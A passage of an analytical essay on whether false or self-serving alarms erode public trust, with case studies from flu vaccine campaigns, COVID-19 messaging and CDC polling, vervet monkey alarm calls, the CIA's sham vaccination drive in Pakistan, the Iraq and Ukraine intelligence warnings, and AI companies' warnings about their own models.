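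Ford was running for election and announced the campaign the day after losing a primary to Ronald Reagan, so the timing looked suspicious. But his scientific advisers had recommended the campaign, and the cost-loss rule partly supports their advice. Even if all 450 of those cases had been fatal, a campaign that could prevent 100,000 deaths in a pandemic would have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.45%. This calculation leaves out the campaign's financial cost and the option of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread.

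The damage to trust is harder to establish. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, some people regarded the campaign as a failure that reduced public confidence in the authorities and lastingly affected people's willingness to seek vaccination. This is their judgement, not a measured change. Any loss of trust may also have come from the side effect rather than the false alarm, a complication that false tornado warnings don't usually raise because they rarely injure the people who obey them.

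### The 2009 pandemic and the vaccine makers

On June 11, 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that a different swine flu virus, H1N1, had caused a pandemic. Governments ordered millions of doses of vaccine, many of which arrived after infections had peaked. The virus spread as widely as predicted, but the disease was much less serious than the alarm had implied, and many countries had large quantities of vaccine left over.

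Manufacturers gained a great deal from the WHO's declaration of a swine flu pandemic in 2009. Some governments had contracts to buy vaccine that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. In June 2010 the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidelines had done paid work for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. The WHO had kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on the declaration. Critics also noticed that a few weeks before the declaration, the WHO had removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from a description of pandemics on its website.

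The same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, criticised the WHO's handling of the pandemic. *Vaccine Narratives and Public Health* explains that the Council held the WHO responsible for proposing vaccines as the way to manage the pandemic. The Council was questioning trust in public health institutions, not in doctors or medicine.

The WHO's formal answer came in 2011 from an outside review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician who had co-written the official history of the 1976 campaign. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing and said no critic had produced direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it faulted the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret, handling conflicts of interest poorly and describing pandemics inconsistently.

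The review is good evidence against corruption but weaker evidence against bias. An adviser with industry ties may sincerely believe that a new virus calls for mass vaccination, and an inquiry would find nothing improper. The WHO intended the secrecy to shield its advisers from outside pressure, but it also prevented anyone from checking their interests when the advice mattered.

### Did people stop getting vaccinated?

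In 2009, people in France were already arguing about the cost of the pandemic vaccination campaign, the secrecy of the vaccine purchases, alarmist official statements, and conflicts of interest among health ministry advisers. Only 8% of the population received the vaccine, according to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France*. Doctors also resented the ministry's advice that people should go to vaccination centres instead of to them.

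Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues (2012), in *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries*, surveyed adults by telephone that winter. These are the shares who had received each vaccine by December 2009 or January 2010:

| Country | Pandemic flu vaccine | Seasonal flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 46% |
| Mexico | 13% | 30% |
| France | 12% | 29% |
| China | 12% | 10% |
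| Germany | 11% | 25% |

In France, Germany and Mexico, at least twice as many adults had taken the seasonal vaccine as the pandemic one, so a general lack of access to flu vaccines can't be why most of those who went without the pandemic vaccine did so. The reports of June 2010 came too late to explain the difference. Suspicion of motives might explain some of it in France, but so might late deliveries, fears about a new vaccine, and the sensible conclusion that the illness was mild.

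Uptake in later years is a better test of the cry-wolf effect. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* followed eight groups at high risk from flu between 2006 and 2016. Seasonal vaccination rose by a modest 5% to 9% in five of them during the pandemic. It fell in most of the groups in the winter of 2010, then stayed fairly stable in most of them for several years. The researchers think the controversy may explain part of this.

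The cry-wolf explanation can't easily account for the whole decline in flu vaccination. Officials had urged people to get both the flu and COVID vaccines during the pandemic, so some decline was likely once that campaign ended, even if nobody had lost trust. The lack of a quick recovery fits the cry-wolf explanation better, although it also fits a loss of interest in flu.

Americans' opinion of their main health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), barely changed between 2009 and 2013. In Gallup polls, 61% rated its work excellent or good in 2009, and 60% did in 2013 (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). The rating fell to 50% in 2014, the year Ebola reached the United States, but was back up to 66% by 2017, so trust in a health agency can recover within three years.

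A Swiss study of the 2009 pandemic, *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, distinguishes trust in an institution's competence from trust in its motives, and describes a crisis of both. The distinction also mattered in Kim and colleagues' experiments with the accountant, where an accusation of dishonesty did more damage than one of ignorance. Vaccination rates don't show which kind of trust is missing, because people who think the WHO is incompetent and people who think drug companies have bought it will both go unvaccinated.

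### Masks and the shortage

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials told healthy people not to wear masks. On February 29, 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams urged people on Twitter to stop buying them. He wrote that masks were not effective in protecting the general public, and that doctors and nurses would be at risk if they couldn't get any. On April 3, the CDC reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings.

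Anthony Fauci, Krause's successor at the infectious disease institute and the best-known government scientist of the pandemic, gave some of the reasons that June. He told the financial website TheStreet that officials had worried because medical masks were in very short supply. Officials also had scientific reasons, since many experts doubted that masks helped healthy people and it was not yet clear how often people without symptoms spread the virus.

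This message was a reassurance, not an alarm, and it was still meant to protect people from the disease, so it falls outside the strict definition of instrumental use. But it was meant to protect nurses and doctors, not the shoppers who heard it. Shoppers who later learned about the shortage had reason to think that officials chose the message partly to reduce demand.

The reversal did not stop people from wearing masks. In June 2020, 65% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had worn one in shops all or most of the time in the past month. Many places required masks by then, so the figure shows compliance rather than trust in the advice. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early advice against masks made the later advice to wear them ineffective.

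### Fauci's changing numbers

Fauci's estimates of herd immunity are a clearer example of an expert adjusting a figure to suit the audience. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic dies out. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each infects only R₀ × (1 − p), and the epidemic shrinks when that number is below one:

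share who must be immune = 1 − 1 / R₀

Early data from China and Italy suggested an R₀ of about 3, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 67%, so most experts said 60% to 70%. Later evidence suggested a higher R₀, partly because a few people at crowded events infected dozens of others. An R₀ of 5 gives a threshold of 80%.

Fauci first gave the usual estimate of 60% to 70% for herd immunity, then raised it to "70, 75 per cent" in November 2020 and "75, 80, 85 per cent" in December. *How much herd immunity is enough*, a New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald, reports his explanation that he raised it partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had used the lower figure when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up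 a bit". He believed the true figure was between 70% and 90%, but wouldn't say 90% publicly because it might discourage people.

Other experts thought the higher figures were reasonable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, agreed that the threshold could be 85% or more but called this a "guesstimate", since nobody knew what numbers to put into the formula. Fauci soon denied having deliberately moved the goalposts and said his earlier figures were guesstimates too, as KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* reported. The two accounts are compatible, because he was unsure within a wide range and let the polls influence which part of it he quoted.

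As with the mask advice, he aimed to protect people. He was like the people who exaggerated the Y2K bug to get repairs started, except that he understated a number. But once people know that a figure depends on the polls, they can't tell whether a new figure reflects a change in the virus or in public opinion. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a speaker in this position can credibly make only vague claims, such as that most people need to be immune.

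Nobody appears to have measured what the admission did to trust. The closest evidence is *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt important information was missing. The survey included only people who already had doubts, and people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

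### A health order at the border

Of the five cases, a US order to expel migrants best fits the definition of instrumental use, if the reports about it are right. The order, which the CDC issued on March 20, 2020, let border officers expel people immediately, without hearing asylum claims. It became known as Title 42, after the part of US law that contains the CDC's power to keep out people who might bring in disease. The stated reason was that the virus could spread in crowded border stations and infect staff and migrants.

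That October, the Associated Press reported that Martin Cetron, the head of the CDC's quarantine division, had refused to support the order because he saw no valid public health reason for it. The AP also reported that Vice President Mike Pence then told the agency's director to go ahead. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-ranking official at the time, later told congressional investigators that most of the evidence had not supported the policy. The New York Times had reported in May 2020 that Stephen Miller, President Donald Trump's adviser on immigration, had been looking since at least 2018 for ways to use disease as a reason to close the border.

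A policy with a political sponsor can still reduce infections, and crowded cells were a real hazard in March 2020. But the Title 42 border order outlasted most other pandemic restrictions. President Joe Biden's administration kept it for more than a year before trying to end it. Republican-led states, several of which had fought other pandemic rules, then sued to preserve it. When it ended in May 2023, border officers had used it more than 2.5 million times, and its supporters and opponents were mostly arguing about immigration.

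Title 42 is nevertheless a poor test of the cry-wolf effect, because the general public did not have to believe it or change their behavior.

### Trust in the CDC from 2019 to 2026

The share of Americans who rated the CDC positively in Gallup polls fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021, stayed at about that level until 2024, and then fell again. During the first drop, the share among Republicans went from 70% to 16%. Figures from Adkins and from Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025) show that the second drop came from Democrats. Each party group includes independents who lean toward that party.

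| Share rating the CDC excellent or good | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 26% |
| Republicans | 19% | 29% | 32% |
| Democrats | 65% | 34% | 20% |

Between the 2024 and 2025 polls, Trump returned to office and appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, as health secretary. Kennedy replaced the CDC's leaders and cut back its routine vaccine recommendations.

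Polls by KFF, a health policy research organisation, show a similar pattern. In March 2020, 85% of Americans, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the CDC for reliable information. By September 2023, only 40% of Republicans did, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). Democrats' trust was still 88% that month but had fallen to 55% by January 2026, according to KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). The comparison with 2020 is rough because the question first concerned the new virus and later vaccines, as KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* shows.

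A third series of polls suggests the pandemic years did much less damage. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* describes polls by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation in which overall trust in the CDC's health recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50% in the spring of 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, only about 40% of Americans told Gallup that the CDC was doing a good job. Many people evidently thought the CDC had performed badly but would still have listened to it. Believing a warning is more like trusting a recommendation than rating an agency's performance, so the Harvard question is probably the better guide to whether people would believe the next warning.

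None of these polls can isolate one cause. Gallup published no rating between 2019 and 2021, a period that included the mask reversal, business and school closures, Title 42, Fauci's changing estimates, the first vaccines, a bitter election and a change of president. Each poll also sampled different people. If people who disliked the CDC became Republicans, the Republican figure would fall even if nobody changed their mind about the agency.

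Democrats and Republicans heard the same advice about masks, yet Republicans' trust in the CDC collapsed while Democrats' stayed high. The advice could have caused this split only in combination with something else, such as what party leaders were saying. The split also makes Title 42 a less likely explanation, since that policy should have angered Democrats more than Republicans. Democrats kept trusting the CDC until Trump's second term, which suggests that people's view of the agency depends heavily on who is running it.

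That does not rule out concern about motives, since a voter may distrust an agency because they distrust its leaders' aims. In *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 68% of respondents thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. KFF found that only 34% had at least some confidence that the agencies act without outside interference (41% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans).

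Asking people about a single decision makes it easier to link their distrust to it. Among people who had heard of the January 2026 cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule, 53% told KFF that the change made them trust health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. But 80% of the Democrats in this group chose "less", and some of them may only have been expressing their opinion of Kennedy.

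CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment in which some people read a revised CDC statement about vaccines, others read a different statement, and a third group read neither. Those who read the revision trusted the CDC less, thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get recommended vaccines. The effect was similar regardless of people's politics, so partisanship doesn't explain every loss of trust.

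The collapse in the CDC's ratings has so far had only a modest effect on belief in vaccines. In January 2026, 47% of Americans trusted the CDC for vaccine information, but 81% were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was safe. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation found that 77% supported requiring vaccination for school. The share who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, still above the 54% of 2019. Parents have decades of experience with these vaccines. With a new disease, they would have no comparable experience and would depend much more on what the CDC told them.

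### Response now or belief later

Fauci feared that a discouraging number would put people off vaccination. Two experiments examined whether officials gain anything by leaving out bad news.

The larger study is *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021). They gave more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, different descriptions of a vaccine. Openness increased support when the facts were neutral or favourable. When the facts were unfavourable, openness made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance that played down the drawbacks lowered both acceptance and trust, and it encouraged conspiracy theories.

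Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitancy caused by candour is at least based on reasons, so officials can answer it. Someone worried about a known side effect may listen to an explanation of how rare it is, but someone who thinks the authorities are hiding something has no reason to believe that explanation.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of false precision in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that better data did not yet exist, and that it would hopefully reduce infections. Everyone then learned that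 the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

At first, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the bad news, both measures fell in both groups, but they fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident announcement. Admitting uncertainty limited the damage even though the cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range. The scenario was imaginary, and nobody suggested that the representative had an ulterior motive. A listener who suspected one would presumably have been less forgiving.

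Vagueness and overconfidence therefore look like poor choices even in the short run. The real trade-off concerns specific bad news, which officials can disclose at the cost of some vaccinations today or withhold at the risk of being believed less tomorrow. Let G be the number of lives that withholding it saves now, q the chance that people find out, and L the number of lives lost later because they no longer listen. Withholding saves lives on balance only if

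G > q × L

If withholding news saves 1,000 lives now but its discovery would cause 20,000 deaths in the next emergency, officials should disclose the news whenever the chance of discovery is above 5%. The weak point in this argument is the number of later deaths, which nobody has measured for any of these cases. An official who gives up 1,000 real lives to protect a hypothetical 20,000 takes a serious risk, and the quick adoption of masks in 2020 suggests that the later death toll is sometimes small.

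The chance of discovery is easier to judge, and officials seem to have underestimated it. If masks worked, the government would have to recommend them once supplies improved, as it did five weeks later, and people would notice the contradiction. Officials could instead have asked people to leave medical masks for hospital staff and cover their faces with cloth. That would have protected supplies without requiring officials to retract anything.

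## Does distrust spread to other warners, and how long does it last?

Distrust can spread to people who did nothing to cause it. The clearest case is Pakistan, where parents turned away from ordinary vaccines and doctors after learning that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover for spying. But distrust often stays with the source that caused it. In Pakistan, it had begun to fade within about a year.

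*Spillover* is the spread of distrust from one warner or subject to another. It matters for AI because the next true warning may come from a university scientist or a government testing agency that has never used an alarm for gain. If people distrust only the company or politician who misled them, they may still believe the scientist or the agency.

A reasonable listener lets distrust spread only as far as the warners seem alike. In the earlier worked example, a listener who was 80% sure that a warner was honest became only 29% sure after one false alarm. Suppose a second warner, whom the listener also trusted at 80%, now raises an alarm about another danger. Let s be the chance that the two warners must be of the same kind, both honest or both self-interested, perhaps because the same people pay them. Otherwise the first warner's behaviour reveals nothing about the second. Then

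confidence in the second warner = s × 29% + (1 − s) × 80%

If the listener sees no chance that the two warners are alike (s = 0), the second warner's alarm raises belief in the danger from 5% to 25%, as if the first alarm had never happened. Belief rises to 20% if s is 20%, and to 16% if s is 50%. If the listener is certain that the two warners are alike, belief reaches only 11%, the same as if the first warner had spoken again.

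### Monkeys that stopped listening

The cleanest experiment on spillover used wild vervet monkeys. Cheney and Seyfarth first published it in 1988 and describe it again in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996). Vervets run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, and look up or run into bushes when they hear an eagle alarm. They also have two different-sounding calls about rival groups. Females often give a long trill, the "wrr", when one approaches, and a "chutter" if the encounter turns aggressive.

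Cheney and Seyfarth recorded one monkey's call, waited until the others could not see that monkey, and played the recording from a hidden loudspeaker when no leopard or rival group was nearby. They repeated this until the listener ignored the call, then played a different call. In *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys*, Allen (2013) recalls helping to plan the experiment and says that suitable moments for the repetitions came only over days and weeks. Open University's *Vocal communication* describes the test with a second caller, which the table also includes.

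| Call the monkeys had learned to ignore | Next call they heard | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One monkey's leopard alarm | The same monkey's eagle alarm | Strong |
| One monkey's wrr | The same monkey's chutter | Weak |
| One monkey's chutter | Another monkey's chutter | Strong |

Other monkeys kept their credibility, and the unreliable monkey lost it only on the subject of its false calls. But the boundary between subjects may be less clear than this suggests. *Context‑dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* (Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler, 2023) points out that male vervets give the same alarms for ground predators and for neighbouring groups, so listeners must use other information to work out what a call means.

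The result may not hold even for other animals. Schibler and Manser tried a version of the experiment on meerkats in 2007 and found no such transfer between calls. Allen reports that they concluded the caller's identity didn't matter to the meerkats in that situation. Yet meerkats can recognise each other's voices. In a later experiment, they became more watchful when two calls from the same meerkat came from opposite sides about four seconds apart, too quickly for it to have moved. Listeners who can tell warners apart evidently don't always keep track of which one is unreliable.

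Distrust probably spills over more widely in people than in vervet monkeys, because people think about a warner's motives. Cheney and Seyfarth say that monkeys do not seem to attribute thoughts to one another. A vervet can learn that a certain call predicts nothing, but apparently doesn't wonder what the caller wanted. A person who suspects a motive has a reason to doubt the same speaker on other subjects, as well as other speakers who want the same thing. People also often know a warner only as "scientists" or "the government", whereas vervets know every member of their group by voice.

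*Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) describes tufted capuchins that give false predator alarms while competing with others for food, which distracts their rivals. Listeners often ignore alarms given in that setting. It is uncertain whether past deception is the reason, but if so, they are discounting alarms based on the situation and not just on who is calling. A capuchin that saw a real predator near the food might then get no response, even if it had never deceived anyone.

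### A sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted proof before launching a raid. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive so that it could get DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's dead sister. Afridi's vaccinators did not know this, and it is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban had already been telling people that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. After the ruse was revealed, they told parents that vaccinators were spies.

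The CIA misused a health programme here, not an alarm, and as far as anyone knows the vaccine was safe. But the programme's stated purpose was a pretext, and the vaccinators whom parents later refused had nothing to do with the deception, so the case is a good test of whether distrust spreads to innocent people.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured the effect on child immunisation using a household survey with records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the dose recorded on a vaccination card. Children who receive the polio vaccine usually get their first dose within three months of birth. Most parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore already decided whether to vaccinate when the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided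 afterwards.

Vaccination might have changed between these two groups for other reasons, such as a change in the economy. The study therefore also compared districts by the share of the 2008 vote that went to a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. Parents in districts with a high share were likelier to hear the Taliban's claims about vaccines, and to believe them. In its simplest form, the comparison is

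effect = change in high-support districts − change in low-support districts

where each change is the vaccination rate among the younger children minus the rate among the older ones. Anything that affected the whole country equally cancels out.

For each standard deviation of extra Islamist support, the share of children with a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and by 5.4 points each for measles and the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine. Depending on the vaccine, only 28% to 45% of children had a card showing they had received it, so these were relative falls of 12% to 20%. The difference between districts at the 10th and 90th percentiles of Islamist support was 23% to 39%.

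This method can't detect a loss of trust that was equally large everywhere, so the national effect may have been larger than estimated. It probably wasn't much larger, because in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age were about the same before and after the news.

Distrust spread well beyond the hepatitis B vaccine that the CIA had used. The study did not cover that vaccine, and vaccination fell for all the vaccines it did cover. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that when children fell ill, parents in districts with more Islamist support became less likely to consult formal medical workers and more likely to use alternatives such as spiritualists and homeopaths. Each standard deviation increase in support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, roughly double the average number.

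Violence probably does not explain the fall in vaccination. Attackers killed 70 health workers in a campaign that started in July 2012, but the children in the study were born by the end of that month, and the attacks were worst in a tribal region that the survey left out. Official records show that vaccination drives did not become less frequent in districts with more Islamist support. For the polio and combined vaccines, the fall was about three percentage points larger among girls than among boys. That fits the sterilisation rumour, which was mostly about girls, and it is hard to see why vaccinators would have skipped girls.

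News of the ruse does not seem to have caused this damage alone. Pakistan's main newspapers and television channels covered it well while generally supporting vaccination, and the fall was larger where fewer people relied on them. It was also larger where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders. The data on news habits come from a 2013 survey, so some of these attitudes could be results of the scandal rather than causes of the fall. Still, the data suggest that distrust spreads most when someone wants to spread it and can point to a real deception.

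The effect shrank among children born after mid-2012. By then vaccinators were showing hesitant parents videos and books in which religious authorities endorsed vaccines, which may explain the recovery. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann contrast this recovery with research that found older medical scandals reduced demand for health care for generations. Those scandals include the Tuskegee study in the United States, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa. Trust may have returned sooner in Pakistan because the ruse was brief and caused no known physical harm to the people it deceived.

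### From Iraq to Ukraine

In 2002 and 2003 the US and British governments warned that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, and used the warning to win support for an invasion. The stockpiles did not exist. People still dispute how much officials misled others and how much they had convinced themselves. The Federation of American Scientists recommends the British book *Failing Intelligence* for its account of how officials "shaped and packaged" the intelligence.

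In late 2021 the same two governments began warning that Russia might be about to invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. This is the closest case to the fear about AI, because the warning was true, the danger was grave, and the warners had already raised a famous false alarm.

At first only Britain and the Baltic states fully accepted the American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, according to a Washington Post reconstruction quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022). Officials in Paris and Berlin remembered how emphatic the United States had been about Iraq. Some also remembered that a few months earlier it had greatly overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive. That error was a false reassurance rather than a false alarm, but it still counted against the Americans' judgement.

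French, German and Ukrainian officials who spoke on the record mostly gave other reasons for their doubts. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) collects their accounts. General Thierry Burkhard, head of France's armed forces, said the French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian build-up, but expected any attack to wait for better weather. The French were right about the cost, but they wrongly assumed it would deter Vladimir Putin.

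Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January 2022 that Russia was prepared to attack Ukraine but had not yet decided to. Just before the invasion, he reportedly told CIA director William Burns that it would not happen. Kahl was in Ukraine when Russia invaded, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out. In May 2023, he said that the American and British services had been a "little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing right after earlier getting it wrong. The earlier errors were false alarms of a sort, since American officials had thought an invasion likely on January 20 and President Joe Biden had told allies that it could come on February 16.

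Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had strong reason to take the warning seriously. He later said that his government had taken the build-up for a threat, and that intelligence agencies "saw the risks differently". But he also had a motive to play the danger down. In January he asked Biden to calm the messaging because it was causing panic in the markets, and he feared that Russia would conquer the country more easily if people fled. His public doubts are therefore weak evidence of what he believed, although an adviser close to him said that Zelensky had thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

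The sceptics mostly agreed that the troops were there and disagreed about what Putin would do with them. If memories of Iraq had been the main reason for doubt, they would probably have questioned the facts. In another passage from the Post's reconstruction, reposted on the link-sharing site Seenthis, a senior American official describes three views among the allies. Many western Europeans thought Putin was using the troops to extract concessions. Many of NATO's newer members in eastern and south-eastern Europe expected a limited attack, while Britain and the Baltic states expected a full invasion. The Baltic states had long been nervous about Russia, so an ally's opinion of Russia probably mattered at least as much as its memory of Iraq.

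The American mistake over Iraq in 2003 may have mattered more where allies had to take the Americans' word. Satellite photographs could show tanks, but the United States relied on secret intelligence for Putin's plans. When doubtful allies asked for more of that intelligence, the Americans shared only some of it. A more trusting ally might have accepted the conclusion without seeing the rest. We can't tell how much of the doubt came from Iraq, and officials who misjudged the invasion may find it more comfortable to blame that American mistake than their own reading of Putin.

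Disbelief weakened Ukraine's defence, whatever its cause. The country's top commander had wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance, and Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the east. In the first days of the invasion, Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders 12 to 1.

### How belief came back

The American and British governments responded to the doubts by publishing much more intelligence than usual. In January 2022 they disclosed that Russia was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Britain's defence ministry published the likely routes of attack, which proved correct. Outsiders could check official claims about troops against commercial satellite images and videos on social media. Estonia's foreign intelligence service published its own estimate that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from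 the second half of February.

Publishing intelligence did not persuade everyone or stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that critics mocked the repeated warnings as crying wolf. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, suggests that publishing the intelligence may have stopped Russia from staging provocations as an excuse for war. If so, warnings about those provocations looked false because they had prevented the events they predicted.

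Being right did more for the agencies' reputation. Gustafson and colleagues judge that the invasion at least partly restored the standing that American and British intelligence had lost over Iraq. Burns went further, saying the credibility of US intelligence had helped hold NATO together, though as head of the CIA he had an interest in saying so. Nobody appears to have measured allied governments' trust before and after the invasion.

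The agencies were also right about only part of what they had predicted. Ukraine's security council secretary recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. An ally weighing the whole record would have good reason to trust the Americans' next warning of an imminent attack, but less reason to trust their forecast of who will win. Gustafson and colleagues also warn that the agencies could lose this trust again, because American officials have since released intelligence in which they had only low or medium confidence.

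### What limits the spread

Listeners can confine their distrust to one warner only if they can tell warners apart. Pakistani parents could not tell an honest vaccinator from one of Afridi's, since even Afridi's vaccinators thought they were working on an ordinary vaccination drive. In the formula above, s was high for good reason. An independent AI researcher would be easier to distinguish from an AI company, but less so if the company paid for the research or supplied the only evidence. Estonia's estimate was useful to doubtful allies because it came from a separate agency with its own reputation. Ten agencies repeating one company's unpublished test result would add no independent evidence.

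How far distrust spreads from one subject to another probably depends on what people think went wrong. If American agencies were wrong about Iraq because they had poor sources there, that is little reason to doubt what they know about Russian troops. If officials shaped the evidence to suit a policy, they could do so on any subject. Kim and colleagues argued that people tend to take a dishonest act as a sign of character, so distrust should spread further after an alarm used as leverage than after an honest mistake. If a faulty test led an AI company to warn wrongly that its model could break into banks, people would have little reason to doubt its warnings about biological weapons. They would have much more reason if the company had invented the danger to win a contract.

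How long distrust lasts depends partly on whether listeners get a chance to find out that it is misplaced. Officials still remembered Iraq almost 19 years later, but the prediction that Russia would invade Ukraine, which anyone could check within a few months, repaired some of the damage. Such a prediction helps only if listeners become convinced in time to act, and French military intelligence did not accept that Russia would invade until the evening before it did.

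## Have AI companies gained from warning about their own products?

AI companies have gained attention and political influence by warning about their own products. Nobody has shown that the warnings brought in money, or that any company invented a danger for that purpose. By the autumn of 2026 the warnings were also doing the companies some harm, because politicians in both US parties had begun to believe them.

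Most of these warnings came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021.

### What each warning was worth

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, and released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. In August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, so OpenAI's withholding of the original no longer offered much protection. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

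The announcement produced headlines about an AI too dangerous to release while OpenAI was trying to raise money. The company set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But Microsoft could test the technology for itself, and nobody has shown that the warning affected the deal. OpenAI lost almost no revenue by holding the model back, because it had no product to sell yet, but the decision annoyed researchers who expected AI laboratories to publish their work.

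The warnings of 2023 were much graver. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it, and in July he announced a new AI company of his own. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but in May they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories gave up nothing by signing and committed to nothing. Two weeks earlier Altman had made a more concrete request, asking the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. OpenAI could have met such a requirement more easily than a newcomer.

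In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, which is stronger evidence that it believed its warning than signing a statement would be. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve millions of users and would have had to limit access anyway. Offering early access to its best product may also have helped Anthropic win large customers.

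Forecasters consulted for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* disagreed about what Anthropic's decision meant for regulation. Those who expected governments to restrict AI early saw it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. If the second group is right, Anthropic's caution may have postponed the rules it had been asking for.

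The warnings became sharper as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In early June 2026 each announced that it had filed preliminary papers. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star, describes their warnings that month. OpenAI predicted that by March 2028 AI systems would design and train their successors with little human help. Both companies suggested international coordination to slow the whole industry, but Anthropic would suspend development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition few people expected to be met soon.

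In September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company with employee-like access. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators even if its rivals did not. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

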